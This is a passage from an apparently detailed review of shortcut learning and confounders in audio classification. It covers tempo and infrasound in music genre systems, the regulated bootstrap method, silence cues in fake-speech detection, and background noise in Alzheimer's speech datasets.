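They tried to rule this out by training simple classifiers to distinguish short frames of the training recordings from frames of the test recordings. If filtering had made the test set unusual, the classifiers should have told the two apart more easily after filtering. On the CAL500 dataset, their measure of the difference was 0.34 and 0.38 in two trials with unaltered recordings, 0.35 after inflation and 0.39 after deflation. The largest change was on another dataset, MSD24k, where two trials without filtering gave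 0.24 and 0.27 and deflation gave 0.39. They treat all these values as much the same. But their classifiers looked at one frame at a time and could only draw straight boundaries, which they admit is a weak method. Such classifiers could easily miss a difference that matters to a model summarising 30 seconds of music.

So deflation alone does not show that a system relies on a confounder. To show that, a researcher has to identify the confounder and predict how the system's answers will change with it, as Pfungst did with the head movements.

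### The ballroom system

The best example is the main experiment in *The "Horse" Inside*. An algorithm by Aggelos Pikrakis had come first in recognising Latin genres, with 77.6% accuracy, at the 2013 round of MIREX, an annual comparison of music analysis programs. The Latin dataset is not public, so Sturm trained the same algorithm on the Ballroom dataset. He merged waltz and Viennese waltz, which left seven labels, and used 492 recordings for training and 206 for testing. The system labelled 190 of the 206 correctly, or 92%.

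Simon Dixon and colleagues created Ballroom for learning the repeating rhythmic patterns typical of each dance. Sturm wanted to know whether the system had learned those patterns, so he first worked out what information it could use. The system takes ten seconds of music, compares the changing shape of the spectrum with copies of itself delayed by up to four seconds, and passes the resulting 800 numbers to a deep neural network. This comparison discards nearly everything about pitch and timbre, so the system can't be using melody, harmony or instruments, only something about timing.

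Sturm next looked for other rules that would reproduce the labels. A nearest-neighbour classifier that used only each recording's tempo labelled many recordings correctly but confused dances with similar tempos. He then doubled or halved the tempos of some dances, as if a person were tapping along at twice or half the speed. The table applies his multipliers to the official competition tempos, in beats per minute.

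| Dance | Competition tempo | Multiplier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samba | 100–104 | ½ | 50–52 |
| Jive | 168–176 | ½ | 84–88 |
| Quickstep | 200–208 | ½ | 100–104 |
| Tango | 124–132 | 1 | 124–132 |
| Waltz | 84–90 | 2 | 168–180 |
| Viennese waltz | 174–180 | 1 | 174–180 |
| Rumba | 100–108 | 2 | 200–216 |
| Cha cha | 120–128 | 2 | 240–256 |

In the second column, samba overlaps with rumba, cha cha with tango, and jive with Viennese waltz. In the last column, only the two waltzes overlap, and they share a label. With these adjusted tempos, the nearest-neighbour classifier did about as well as the neural network.

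This doesn't quite show that tempo alone is enough, because Sturm chose the multipliers by dance. A real classifier isn't given the dance in advance, so it would need some other cue to identify which recordings to count at double speed. Sturm also found another rule, with no obvious connection to music. A classifier that used only the average and spread of the 800 numbers, and how often they cross 0.5, was right more than 70% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing.

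#### Changing pitch and tempo

Sturm then ran inflation and deflation by changing either the pitch or the tempo without affecting the other. He increased each change in 1% steps until the system's answer switched, and listened to several of the results to check that they still sounded right.

Pitch shifts of up to 16%, or about two and a half semitones, made little difference, as he had expected from the features. But changing the tempo by stretching or shortening recordings by no more than about 5 or 6% (5% of a 30-second excerpt is 1.5 seconds) was enough to move the system from 190 correct answers down to chance, or up to a perfect score.

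The direction of the changes is more informative than their size. To correct the 16 mistakes, Sturm mostly had to move recordings towards the typical tempo of their class, and to make the 190 correct answers wrong, he had to move them away from it. He had to speed up twelve cha chas by an average of only 3.7 beats per minute, and the system then labelled most of them tango, the dance with the next fastest official tempo. If the system were merely failing on unfamiliar sounds, there would be no particular reason to expect that mistake. The new tempos were also familiar, since the training set contained plenty of music at those speeds with other labels.

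He also stretched every test recording by 32 different amounts, up to 15% in either direction, without searching for ones that caused failures. The system gave nine in ten recordings at least three different labels across their stretched versions. It still labelled about two thirds of the stretched waltzes "waltz", but it mislabelled most of the stretched versions of every other dance.

#### Noise bursts and stress patterns

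Real recordings differ in much besides tempo, so Sturm also made 200 artificial ones. Each was one short burst of noise repeated at a steady rate over faint background noise, with rates ranging from 50 to 260 bursts per minute. They all have the same rhythm, if they have one, but the system gave them different labels at different rates, with high confidence.

For jive, quickstep and tango, these rates matched the training tempos and their halves and doubles. For samba they matched only half the training tempo, and for cha cha and rumba they matched double. These are the same multipliers as in the table, although this time nobody had given the system the dance labels. The result supports Sturm's guess that the network had learned to "count" some dances at twice or half speed.

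Sturm then stressed every second, third or fourth burst, either by giving it four times the amplitude of the others or by removing the low frequencies from the others. This imitates metre, the grouping of beats into bars. Waltzes have three beats to a bar, but the system did not favour "waltz" when every third burst was stressed. At most rates, it gave the same answer whichever bursts he stressed.

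#### How much depends on tempo

Sturm reasoned that if only tempo mattered, he should be able to get any label for any recording by changing its speed. At about 130 beats per minute, the system labelled every cha cha, jive and tango in the test set "tango". At about 96, it labelled every cha cha, rumba and tango "rumba". But he found no tempo at which all 206 recordings received the same label, so the system must use something else as well. This is consistent with Sturm's conclusion that the system exploits some cue closely related to tempo and does not recognise rhythmic patterns.

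Sturm argues that defending tempo as a good way to recognise a ballroom dance changes the task after the fact. Dixon and colleagues designed their rhythm features to ignore tempo, and several recordings in Ballroom break the official tempo rules. Sturm also describes a hypothetical system that recognises the waltz rhythm perfectly and guesses among the other six dances. Its average recall would be about 28.5%, so a researcher comparing scores would reject it in favour of the system that depends on tempo.

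The ballroom experiments are better evidence than the equalisation tests because each result narrows down which cue the system uses. The system can tolerate quite large pitch shifts, which its features ignore. Tempo changes produce the mistakes one would predict, and noise bursts produce similar labels without any music. The experiments still concern only one system trained on one dataset, in which the classes happen to have narrow and mostly distinct tempo ranges.

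### Music that the systems rate as typical

Sturm also tried the reverse, making new music and keeping the pieces that a system classified most confidently. If a system has learned what reggae is, the pieces it most confidently labels as reggae should sound like reggae.

For the 2012 paper, Sturm took 1,198 short loops from GarageBand, Apple's music-making program, and combined them at random, four at a time. AdaBFFs and SRCAM each labelled the results. For each genre, he kept one excerpt that the system had labelled with high confidence. Twenty people then tried to name the genres of these excerpts. Each had first shown that they knew the genres by correctly labelling ten real excerpts from GTZAN.

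The listeners got an average of 1.85 out of 20 right, while guessing would give 2, and nobody got more than four. Nine in ten thought SRCAM's reggae excerpt was country, because it contained a loud banjo. Most thought AdaBFFs's rock excerpt was jazz, because it had a walking bass.

The ballroom system did little better. Sturm generated 6,020 random drum patterns using the sounds of a jive band, all at jive tempo and with a stressed bass drum on the first beat of each bar. The system gave 447 of them its maximum confidence. It labelled 128 of these jive, 122 waltz and 79 tango, and spread the rest over the other four dances. Sturm could hear little of the assigned dances in them. All the patterns were in the same narrow tempo range, so the system does not respond to the nominal tempo alone. It may have been responding to how densely the random notes fell.

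These experiments show that a system can confidently assign a genre to music that people would not recognise as that genre. They are weaker evidence about how the systems handle ordinary recordings. None of the systems could answer "none of these", and random combinations of loops are very different from anything in GTZAN. The listeners said that many of the excerpts sounded like several genres at once. A person forced to choose a label for such a mixture might also rely on the banjo.

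### Tempo and tuning in other systems

*¿El Caballo Viejo?* (2015) describes a test of Pikrakis's contest-winning system on the Latin dataset itself. As in the ballroom results, tempo changes of at most 6% greatly lowered or raised the system's performance.

According to Sturm, tempo did not seem to be a confounder in the Latin dataset, so the system could not simply have inferred genre from tempo, as it largely could with Ballroom. The researchers concluded that it was using some low-level property tied to absolute time, but did not say which. Perhaps the network had learned the details of particular delays in its 800 numbers, and a small change of speed shifted them. The same sensitivity to tempo can therefore come from a shortcut in the dataset or from overly rigid features in the model, and only knowledge of the dataset helps to distinguish the two.

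Pitch can matter to other systems, though it hardly mattered to the ballroom one. Musicians tune their instruments to a reference frequency, often 440 Hz for the A above middle C, but the reference varies between recordings. Being slightly sharp throughout doesn't change a recording's genre, but if one genre's recordings tend to be sharper than another's, a classifier could use the difference. Qin and Lerch (2019), in *Tuning Frequency Dependency in Music Classification*, shifted the pitch of recordings and measured how the accuracy of a neural genre classifier varied with the shift. They present the classifier as an example of a system that may depend on tuning, which they regard as an irrelevant and confounding variable.

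Measuring accuracy over a range of shifts has an advantage over deflation. The tester chooses the shifts in advance and applies them to every recording, so the results show how much a given shift lowers accuracy on average, as well as whether some shift can cause a failure. They also show why no single transformation works as a general test for "horses". The ballroom system would easily pass a tuning test because its features discard pitch, but its answers depend heavily on tempo.

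### Adversarial examples

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, to make a model fail. Christian Szegedy and colleagues made them for image classifiers by calculating which tiny change to the picture would increase the model's error most. Gouyon and colleagues report that, for every correctly classified test image, this method produced an altered version that looked the same to a person but got a wrong label, and that it could make the model choose any of the wrong classes. Deflation gets a similar result by trial and error, without access to the model's internals.

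Sturm reported in 2015 that he and his colleagues had made another music system assign various wrong genres to the same classical and country pieces by changing the recordings in ways that were hard to hear.

Such attacks can reveal what a music system relies on, as Sturm and Flexer argue, but usually only after further work. If nearly every image that a network classifies correctly has an adversarial neighbour, then finding one is weak evidence that the network uses a shortcut. A network could rely mainly on the intended signal and still change its answer after some tiny change to the input. It is more useful to look for what the successful changes have in common. In the ballroom case this was tempo, which could then be tested separately. Faint noise spread over the whole spectrum, however, may not correspond to anything a person could name.

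### Testing one frequency at a time

*I Guess That's Why They Call it the Blues* (2026) makes the search more systematic by introducing FreqRex, a tool that looks for the frequencies in a recording that a model's answer depends on. The researchers tried it on eight models, using one dataset of music genres and one of emotions in singing.

FreqRex uses three kinds of frequency set. A set is *sufficient* if the model still gives the same label when it receives only those frequencies. A sufficient set is also *necessary* if removing it from the recording changes the label. A *complete* set also restores the model's original confidence.

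For all eight models, the researchers could frequently change the label by altering just one frequency. This is about as small as an equalisation can get, and much finer than the 2012 filters. It suggests that this kind of sensitivity has persisted since the systems that Sturm tested. But FreqRex searches for the right frequency, so the caution about deflation applies here too. The results do not show how often altering a randomly chosen frequency would change the label.

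The researchers also combined several sufficient sets, and the models still gave the label that each set had received separately. The combinations did not sound like music, and the researchers doubt that anyone would accept them as examples of the genre. This test resembles Sturm's experiments with random loops and has the same weakness, because a genre classifier has to assign a genre even to a sound that isn't music.

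Treating frequencies as independent creates another difficulty. *If It's Good Enough for You, It's Good Enough for Me* (2026), which studies whether the frequencies that suffice for one model also suffice for others, explicitly assumes that each frequency is either present or absent and that none affects any other. In real recordings, frequencies are correlated, since a plucked string produces a series of related frequencies together. Removing just one creates a sound that the string could not have made, and the model may never have encountered anything like it in training. Finding the smallest sufficient set exactly also takes too much computation, so the reported sets are only approximately minimal, and a frequency's presence in one doesn't prove that the model needed it.

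## Separating the effects of known confounders

In 2014, Joakim Andén and Stéphane Mallat reported some of the best genre recognition scores on GTZAN, with different versions of their system labelling between 81% and 91% of the excerpts correctly. In *Analysing Scattering-Based Music Content Analysis Systems*, Rodríguez-Algarra, Sturm and Maruri-Aguilar (2016) investigated how the systems achieved these scores. They began by reading the program that turned each recording into numbers, rather than by searching for alterations that made the systems fail, and found a specific possible explanation to test.

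### Sound below 20 Hz

Andén and Mallat's systems describe a recording using the *scattering transform*. Its first layer splits the sound into narrow frequency bands with 85 filters and measures the strength of each band over time, giving 85 numbers for each of 80 moments in an excerpt. A second layer filters these 85 curves to measure how quickly each band's strength rises and falls. By design, small shifts in time or pitch hardly change the numbers, which suits music well.

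Twelve of the 85 numbers came from filters centred below 20 Hz, roughly the lowest frequency people can hear. Sound below this limit is called *infrasound*. The classifier was a support vector machine, which labels a recording by comparing it with stored training examples. It used all 85 numbers, so it could exploit infrasound, but only if GTZAN's recordings contained infrasound that differed between genres.

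To check this, the researchers trained new systems on two splits of GTZAN, one random and one curated by hand, with an artist filter and without 70 repeated or distorted excerpts. They report recall averaged over the ten genres. The error rates here are 100% minus that figure, so guessing gives 90%. With first-layer features, the error rose from 20.8% on the random split to 45.0% on the curated one. Some of the clearest differences between the two training sets were in the infrasound values.

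A support vector machine combines all its inputs, so it is hard to see which ones matter. The researchers replaced it with a decision tree, which applies a series of tests to one input at a time, such as whether the energy in a certain band exceeds some level. A tree that received only the twelve infrasonic numbers, which describe sound too low for people to hear, had an error of 39.6% on the random split. That is close to what Tzanetakis and Cook first achieved on GTZAN.

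The tree's error on the curated split was 77.5%, although Rodríguez-Algarra's doctoral thesis, *A Critical Look at the Music Classification Experiment Pipeline* (2020), gives 60.6% for the same test. By either figure, infrasound was much less useful when the artists were new, so a good deal of it probably identifies particular artists or duplicated recordings.

The tree showed that the information was available, but not that Andén and Mallat's systems depended on it. The researchers therefore filtered the test recordings to weaken everything below 20 Hz by at least 30 decibels, and checked that they could not hear the difference. They then ran the already trained support vector machines on the filtered recordings.

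| Features | Random split | Random split, filtered | Curated split | Curated split, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spectrum | 22.0% | 60.8% | 46.7% | 69.9% |
| Scattering, one layer | 20.8% | 68.4% | 45.0% | 77.6% |
| Scattering, two layers | 12.0% | 49.2% | 33.5% | 55.5% |
| Scattering, three layers | 16.4% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 46.8% |

*Error rates on GTZAN, before and after filtering the test recordings.*

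A targeted filter that made no audible change to the recordings more than tripled the error of the one-layer system on the random split. Rodríguez-Algarra reports that 30 rounds of deflation with random equalisation had also raised this system's error, from about 21% to 68%, but without identifying the frequencies responsible. The targeted filter required no search and treated every recording the same way.

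The curated split and the filter also affected genres differently. With one-layer features, the system recognised more of the classical excerpts on the curated split but fewer after filtering, while the opposite happened for country. Infrasound is therefore a distinct confounder from GTZAN's repeated artists and duplicates, although they are related.

#### Training on filtered recordings

A later experiment in Rodríguez-Algarra's thesis complicates the conclusion, suggested by these results, that infrasound supplied many of the correct answers. He filtered the training recordings as well, and the one-layer system's error on filtered test recordings fell to 26.4%, not much worse than the original 20.8%. The same system's error on unfiltered recordings was 69.6%.

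He suggests that the filter weakens infrasound without erasing the differences between genres. If it reduces a band by the same proportion in every recording, those differences remain at a lower level, and a system trained on filtered recordings can still learn them.

But the same figures would also appear if infrasound contributed little. The features are logarithms, so cutting a band's strength by a fixed proportion subtracts a fixed amount from its feature value. After filtering, the twelve infrasonic values of every test recording are far lower than any in the training data. A support vector machine that compares whole sets of values could fail for that reason alone, even if those twelve had never helped it to tell genres apart. Using the same filter setting in training and testing would remove the problem.

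The 2016 experiment therefore shows that the systems' answers depend on infrasound, but not how many of their correct answers came from it. Infrasound probably helped, because the tree shows that it predicts the labels well, and a learning method will usually exploit such an input. Swapping the infrasound between recordings of different genres would be a cleaner test, because it would keep the levels normal while removing the link with the labels.

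### Keeping the trained system the same

Another weakness of the 2016 comparison of splits is that the systems with 20.8% and 45.0% error differed in both their training and their test recordings. The second system's higher error could mean that it had learned less, that its test was harder, or that it could no longer benefit from recognising artists. An ordinary artist filter always mixes these effects because it changes both the training set and the test set.

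It also allows few repetitions. GTZAN has only nine blues artists, so its blues excerpts can form at most nine groups with no artist in common. With so few splits, a result may depend heavily on which artists are in the test set.

Rodríguez-Algarra, Sturm and Dixon (2019), in *Characterising Confounding Effects in Music Classification Experiments through Interventions*, proposed training each system once and testing it on two sets that differ only in whether a chosen confounder can help. They call the set in which it cannot help *regulated*. They describe two main ways to make one:

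- **Choosing the recordings.** The researcher decides which recordings go into the test set according to a property such as artist, album or recording device. This requires knowing that property for every recording.
- **Altering the audio.** The researcher changes the sound in a way that keeps the correct label but breaks the confounder's link with it, for example by stretching the tempo. This doesn't require information about each recording, but some confounders, including the artist, can't be filtered out.

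They warn against applying the same fixed alteration to both the training and test recordings, because the link may survive it. The thesis experiment with filtered training recordings may be an example.

#### Regulated bootstrap

To regulate the artist without changing the trained system, they adapted the *bootstrap*, a standard statistical method. For a genre with 100 excerpts, the bootstrap makes 100 random draws, putting each excerpt back before the next draw. The drawn excerpts form the training set. Because some are drawn several times, the training set contains about 63 different excerpts on average, and the other 37 form the ordinary test set.

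The researchers then make a second test set by removing every excerpt whose artist also appears in the training set. They do not add these excerpts to the training set, so the trained system stays the same.

In a genre dominated by a few artists, this would often leave no excerpts for testing. The *regulated bootstrap* therefore sets a minimum number of test excerpts per genre, which was ten for GTZAN. If fewer remain, it picks artists at random and reserves all their excerpts for testing until it reaches the minimum. It then redraws the training set from the other excerpts.

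The thesis gives an example with five recordings and a minimum of two. Artist E performs recording 1, E and F perform recording 2 together, F performs 3, G performs 4 and H performs 5. Suppose the procedure sets aside G and H and then happens to draw only recordings 1 and 3 for training. The ordinary test set is then 2, 4 and 5. Both artists on recording 2 also appear in the training set, so the regulated test set contains only 4 and 5.

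In simulations on GTZAN, disco needed this extra step in about one draw in a thousand, while blues needed it almost every time. The method also relies on knowing each excerpt's artist. By 2019, the researchers had identified all but 23 of GTZAN's 1,000 excerpts, and they treated each unidentified one as the work of a different artist.

### Measuring the effect

Suppose a system scores *y* on the ordinary test set and *y*′ on the regulated one. A single pair of scores shows how much that system loses. With many systems, a researcher can look for a general relationship, and the simplest is a straight line:

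*y*′ = α*y* + κ

Here α is the slope and κ is a constant. If the confounder makes no difference, α is 1 and κ is 0.

An effect is *additive* if α is close to 1 but κ is not 0, so that every system's score falls by about the same amount. If κ is −0.10, a score of 0.80 falls to 0.70 and a score of 0.40 falls to 0.30. The average of *y* − *y*′ over all systems estimates the loss.

In the *multiplicative* case, κ is close to 0 but α is not 1, so every system loses about the same proportion of its score. If α is 0.75, a score of 0.80 falls to 0.60, while 0.40 falls to 0.30. The better system stays ahead, but it loses twice as much and its lead shrinks from 0.40 to 0.30, which an average loss would not show.

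Real systems may not follow either pattern. One type of system may ignore a confounder that another depends on, in which case a single line describes neither well.

#### Two confounders at once

With two confounders, the researcher tests each system on four sets: the original, one with the first confounder regulated, one with the second regulated, and one with both. If *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the scores with one regulated and *y*₁₂ is the score with both, the sum of the separate losses is

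Δ_A = (*y* − *y*₁) + (*y* − *y*₂)

and the joint loss is

Δ_R = *y* − *y*₁₂.

Suppose a system scores 0.80 originally, 0.65 with the first confounder regulated, 0.70 with the second regulated and 0.60 with both regulated. The separate losses of 0.15 and 0.10 sum to 0.25, but the joint loss is only 0.20, so Δ_R − Δ_A is −0.05. The effects overlap, as they might if both confounders gave the system some of the same information. A joint score of 0.55 would make the difference zero, meaning no interaction, and a joint score of 0.50 would make it +0.05, meaning the effects reinforce each other.

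This calculation assumes that unrelated losses add up, which can be misleading if the effects multiply instead. In the example, the first regulation leaves 81.25% of the score and the second leaves 87.5%. If these effects were independent and multiplied, the joint score would be 0.80 × 0.8125 × 0.875, or about 0.57. The measure would then be about −0.02, suggesting a small overlap where there was none. A negative value is therefore convincing evidence of shared information only if it is further below zero than −0.02.

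### Artists and infrasound in GTZAN

Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues applied the procedure to GTZAN's repeated artists and its infrasound. They drew 40 training sets and trained 96 systems on each, one for every combination of 12 feature sets and 8 learning methods, for a total of 3,840 systems. Four of the feature sets used the scattering transform, and the other eight described properties such as rhythm, pitch and timbre. They did not tune the learning methods, because they wanted a wide range of scores rather than the best ones.

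| | Artists regulated | Infrasound filtered out |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss in mean recall | 8.5 points | 9.8 points |
| Genre losing the largest share of its recall | Blues, over 53% | Jazz, 37.2% |
| Genre losing the smallest share | Metal, 7.7% | Hip hop, 5.5% |
| Agreement with the original ranking (Kendall's τ) | 0.91 | 0.52 |

Kendall's τ compares two rankings. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

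#### Repeated artists

The regulated test sets were smaller than the ordinary ones, so the researchers checked whether size could explain the lower scores. They randomly removed excerpts from the ordinary sets to make them the same size. Systems then matched or beat their full-set scores 53.7% of the time, as one would expect if size made little difference. With the artists regulated, they did so only 12.8% of the time.

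The loss was roughly multiplicative. The best-fitting line, with a slope of 0.712 and a constant of 0.034, accounted for about 93% of the variation in the regulated scores. It predicts that a system scoring 0.60 on the ordinary test will score about 0.46 on the regulated one, and that a system scoring 0.30 will score about 0.25. It predicts no loss at about 0.12, just above the 0.10 expected from guessing, which makes sense because a system that is only guessing gains nothing from familiar artists.

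The features also mattered. Systems using one-layer scattering features lost 15.8 points on average, compared with 4 points for those using timbre and dynamics.

Yet the ranking barely changed. A τ of 0.91 means that, ignoring ties, only about one pair of methods in 22 swapped order. In Sturm's audit, the artist filter changed the rank of four systems out of five. But the audit also changed the training sets, so some of those rank changes may have come from what the systems learned. The 96 methods here also ranged from poor to fairly good, and when scores vary that much, the overall ranking can stay stable even if methods with similar scores swap places.

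The trained system stays the same, so a change in training can't explain the drop in performance, but recognising voices or studios may not fully explain it either. The drop was largest for blues, which has the fewest artists. Two songs by one blues artist tend to share a style as well as a singer, so removing familiar artists also removes the music for which legitimate cues work best.

#### Infrasound

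Filtering caused an average loss of 9.8 points, but almost no system lost close to that amount. Mean recall fell by 41% to 57% for the scattering feature sets and by no more than 4% for any other. Many common features already discard infrasound, so filtering it out makes little difference to them. Scattering features had seemed clearly better than the rest before filtering, but all except the two-layer version ranked at the bottom afterwards.

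This explains why filtering changed the ranking so much. A τ of 0.52 means about one in four pairs of methods swapped order. With two-layer features, the simple method naive Bayes went from worst to best among the learning methods, excluding a badly configured neural network that performed near chance throughout.

Hip hop lost the least from the filter, while jazz, which has no obvious reason to contain infrasound, lost the most. This pattern is hard to explain by saying that very low frequencies are a real part of some genres, such as hip hop with its deep bass drums.

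When the researchers also filtered the recordings on which the systems had already been trained, average recall on those recordings fell by 28 points. They infer that the systems often recognised training recordings by their infrasound, or by something related such as overall energy. The earlier caution applies to all these filtering results, because the systems were trained on unfiltered recordings and the filtered ones give them unfamiliar values. Regulating the artist avoids this problem because it doesn't change the audio.

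#### The overlap between them

The interaction measure was centred on zero for the systems that ignored infrasound, since only the artists affected their scores, but it was mostly negative for scattering systems. Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues conclude that the two effects overlap, and suggest that one artist's recordings are likely to share recording conditions. The decision tree from 2016 supports this, because infrasound helped it much less on the curated split.

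The size of the losses weakens the argument, though. One-layer systems had a mean recall of about 0.57 and lost about 28% of it when the artists were regulated and 57% when the infrasound was filtered out. If these losses were independent and proportional, the measure would still be about −0.09. The researchers suggest converting scores to a logarithmic scale, on which multiplicative effects become additive. Until someone does that, the negative sign is weak evidence that artists and infrasound provide the same information.

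### Only known suspects

The procedure can measure a confounder only after somebody has suspected it, so a system that keeps its score on every regulated test may still rely on something that nobody has thought to regulate. The researchers could filter out infrasound in 2019 because they had noticed the twelve low-frequency inputs three years earlier. Even then, they could not say exactly which infrasonic patterns went with which genres.

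The procedure also measures only a confounder's effects at test time. Measuring how it affects what a system learns would require varying the training set while keeping the test recordings the same. Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues note that this is easy when the regulation alters the audio, but that regulating artists this way would need a new version of the resampling.

Sturm and Flexer later described the 2019 procedure as a refinement of a general framework for detecting confounding. In their tempo test on the Ballroom dataset, they also kept the trained models fixed, but they did not use the 2019 procedure's resampling.

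Other researchers have kept the test fixed and varied the training. *Addressing the confounds of accompaniments in singer identification* (2020) treats the backing instruments as a confounder in singer recognition. The researchers trained models on four types of data and tested them all on the same unaltered songs, with no album in both the training and test sets. *Beyond File-Level Splits* (2026), which studies music stored as notes instead of sound, keeps the test pieces fixed and removes related pieces from the training data. Since a model might do worse simply because it has less to learn from, the researchers also test the effect of removing a matched amount of training data at random.

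## Withholding the signal the model is meant to use

The 2019 procedure needs a known confounder. A researcher who doesn't suspect a particular one can instead remove the intended signal and measure the score without it. For example, the researcher can cut the speech and keep the silence when the task is to tell real speech from fake, or leave out the song when the task is to answer questions about it. Any score clearly above chance must then come from something other than the intended signal.

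One way to run this test is to train a new model on what remains after removing the intended signal, as with the decision tree that received only GTZAN's infrasound. A high score shows that the information is available, but not that models trained on whole recordings use it. The other way is to take a model trained on whole recordings and test it on the remainder. This is closer to the question people usually care about, but the model may respond oddly to unfamiliar input.

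### Silence in fake speech

ASVspoof is a series of public challenges in detecting fake speech, and researchers widely use its datasets to train and compare detectors. In *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) noticed that the real recordings in the 2019 dataset tend to begin and end with much longer silences than the fakes. Many of the fakes come from text-to-speech programs, which produce speech with little silence around it because developers usually trim the silence from the training recordings.

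Müller and colleagues trained a small neural network to distinguish real speech recordings from fake ones using only the length of the silence at the start, with no information about the speech itself. Its *equal error rate*, which is the error rate when a detector is set to misclassify the same share of real recordings as fake ones, was 15.1%, compared with 50% for guessing.

They then trained three larger networks on the audio itself. With whole recordings, the error rates were 5.9%, 7.5% and 8.3%. After they trimmed the silence from both ends of every recording, the rates rose to between 26% and 27%, worse than that of the network given only the length of the silence.

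They also gave the networks random 2.4-second slices, which often miss the silence at the ends of the recordings, and the error rose to between 19% and 25%. The smaller amount of speech in a slice can't explain much of the rise, because slicing recordings whose silence had already been removed changed the error by less than two percentage points.

These detectors did much better with the silence than without it, but each comparison involves two separately trained networks. To test what a single network depends on, Müller and colleagues took a network trained on untrimmed recordings and trimmed only the test recordings. Its error rose from 7.4% to 35.3%. Some of the increase could be due to unfamiliar input, since a network of the same type trained on trimmed recordings had an error of 27%.

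Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, separate these effects more fully by testing all four combinations. They used WavLM Base, a 12-layer network pretrained on 960 hours of speech. They left it unchanged and trained a small classifier on the output of one layer at a time. The table gives equal error rates for the fourth layer, in one of the two versions they tried.

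| | Tested with silence | Tested without silence |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with silence | 1.5% | 7.8% |
| Trained without silence | 5.4% | 6.0% |

The detector in the first row clearly used the silence, since its error rose fivefold when the silence was removed. But it had also learned a good deal about the speech, because its error on trimmed recordings was less than two points higher than that of the detector trained on them. Both did far better on trimmed recordings than the 2021 networks, so a newer model can find much more evidence of fakery in the speech itself. It will still use the silence if the training data include it. Trimming only the test recordings raised the error at all 12 layers, by 6 to 20 points.

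#### Later datasets

The organisers of the 2021 challenge had heard reports of this problem, so they tested for it. *ASVspoof 2021* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes how, without telling the contestants, they included test recordings from which a program had removed everything except speech. The ten best systems did substantially worse on these recordings, especially when the fakes came from text-to-speech programs. Voice conversion, the other kind of fake, alters a real recording to sound like another speaker, so it keeps the original silences.

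*Assessing the Impact of Speaker Identity in Speech Spoofing Detection* (2026) uses the hidden recordings as a separate test, specifically to stop detectors from relying on the gaps. *ASVspoof 5* (2024), the newest dataset in the series, replaces the old source of real speech, about 100 speakers in an anechoic chamber, with recordings that are not of studio quality. Silence may still predict the label in the new recordings, so a silence-only test is still worth running on them.

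In some datasets, silence indicates fake audio instead of real audio. *DeepFake Doctor* (2025) reports that FakeAVCeleb, a dataset of faked videos, has silence at the start of its fake audio, and that detectors trained on labelled examples use it. Elabid and Arar also tested a silence-only classifier on In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake recordings of public figures. The classifier had learned from ASVspoof that long silences indicate real speech, and its error was between 49% and 58%, no better than guessing. In In-the-Wild, the typical fake has a longer silence at the start than the typical real recording.

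#### Whether silence is a fair clue

Recorded silence contains faint room noise and traces of the microphone, which a speech synthesiser may imitate badly. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing*, found that the content of the silence differs between fake and real speech and varies with the program that generated the fake. Müller and colleagues therefore accept the content of silence as legitimate evidence and object only to its length. The ASVspoof organisers make the same distinction.

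The length of the silence is related to synthesis, since text-to-speech programs do leave silence out. But length also depends on how someone cut the recording, and a forger can change it in seconds by pasting silence onto each end. The content of the silence is a fairer clue, but it is still unsafe to rely on alone because a forger can cut the silence out altogether.

### The silent parts of Alzheimer's recordings

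Researchers hope to detect Alzheimer's disease from the way people speak. The largest public dataset for this is the Pitt corpus, in which people with and without the disease describe a drawing of a kitchen scene. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) adapted the speech network wav2vec 2.0 to this task. They trained it separately on whole recordings, on the participant's speech alone and on the silences alone, and did the same with a Mandarin dataset from a hospital in Shanghai.

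| Training and test material | Pitt | Pitt, noise reduced | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole recording | 97.2% | 82.0% | 81.0% |
| Participant's speech | 90.3% | 77.4% | 73.5% |
| Silence | 98.9% | 63.1% | 57.3% |

*Accuracy in detecting Alzheimer's disease.*

The silences alone gave the best result on Pitt. Liu and colleagues used one recording per person from 168 people with probable or possible Alzheimer's and 99 without it, so always answering "Alzheimer's" would be right about 63% of the time. When they reduced the background noise and evened out the volume, the network's accuracy on silence fell to almost exactly this level. The same processing hardly affected the Mandarin results, which suggests that it does little damage to useful information about the disease. The clue in Pitt was therefore probably background noise that differed between the two groups.

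Liu and colleagues also took networks trained only on the participants' speech and tested how well they predicted the participants' diagnoses from the interviewer's speech. Accuracy was 83.1% on Pitt and 64.1% on the Mandarin data. An interviewer may speak differently to someone who is confused, which would be a real effect of the illness, but it is hard to see why that would matter so much more in Pitt. Background noise is a simpler explanation, since both voices were recorded with it. This is stronger evidence than the silence-only score because it shows that a network trained on the intended signal had also learned something else.

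#### Pauses as symptoms

Silence can also be a symptom of Alzheimer's. The disease affects language and memory, and someone searching for a word may pause for longer. It would not be a flaw, then, if a detector scored well by measuring those pauses.

Liu and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by joining all the silent segments of a recording into one piece and not using the lengths of the individual pauses. The length of the joined piece might still have been informative if some people paused for only a few seconds in total. But noise reduction, which doesn't shorten pauses, brought the accuracy down to chance, so pause length can't have contributed much to the 98.9%.

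Whether the same objection applies elsewhere depends on the illness and on how the researchers removed the speech. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, repeated the test on five other clinical datasets, using simple classifiers on several kinds of features. With wav2vec features, the weighted F-scores were:

| Dataset | What the classifier had to detect | Whole recording | Silence only |
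|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria, a disorder of the muscles used in speech | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| NeuroVoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| UCLASS | Where the recording was made | 0.85 | 0.89 |

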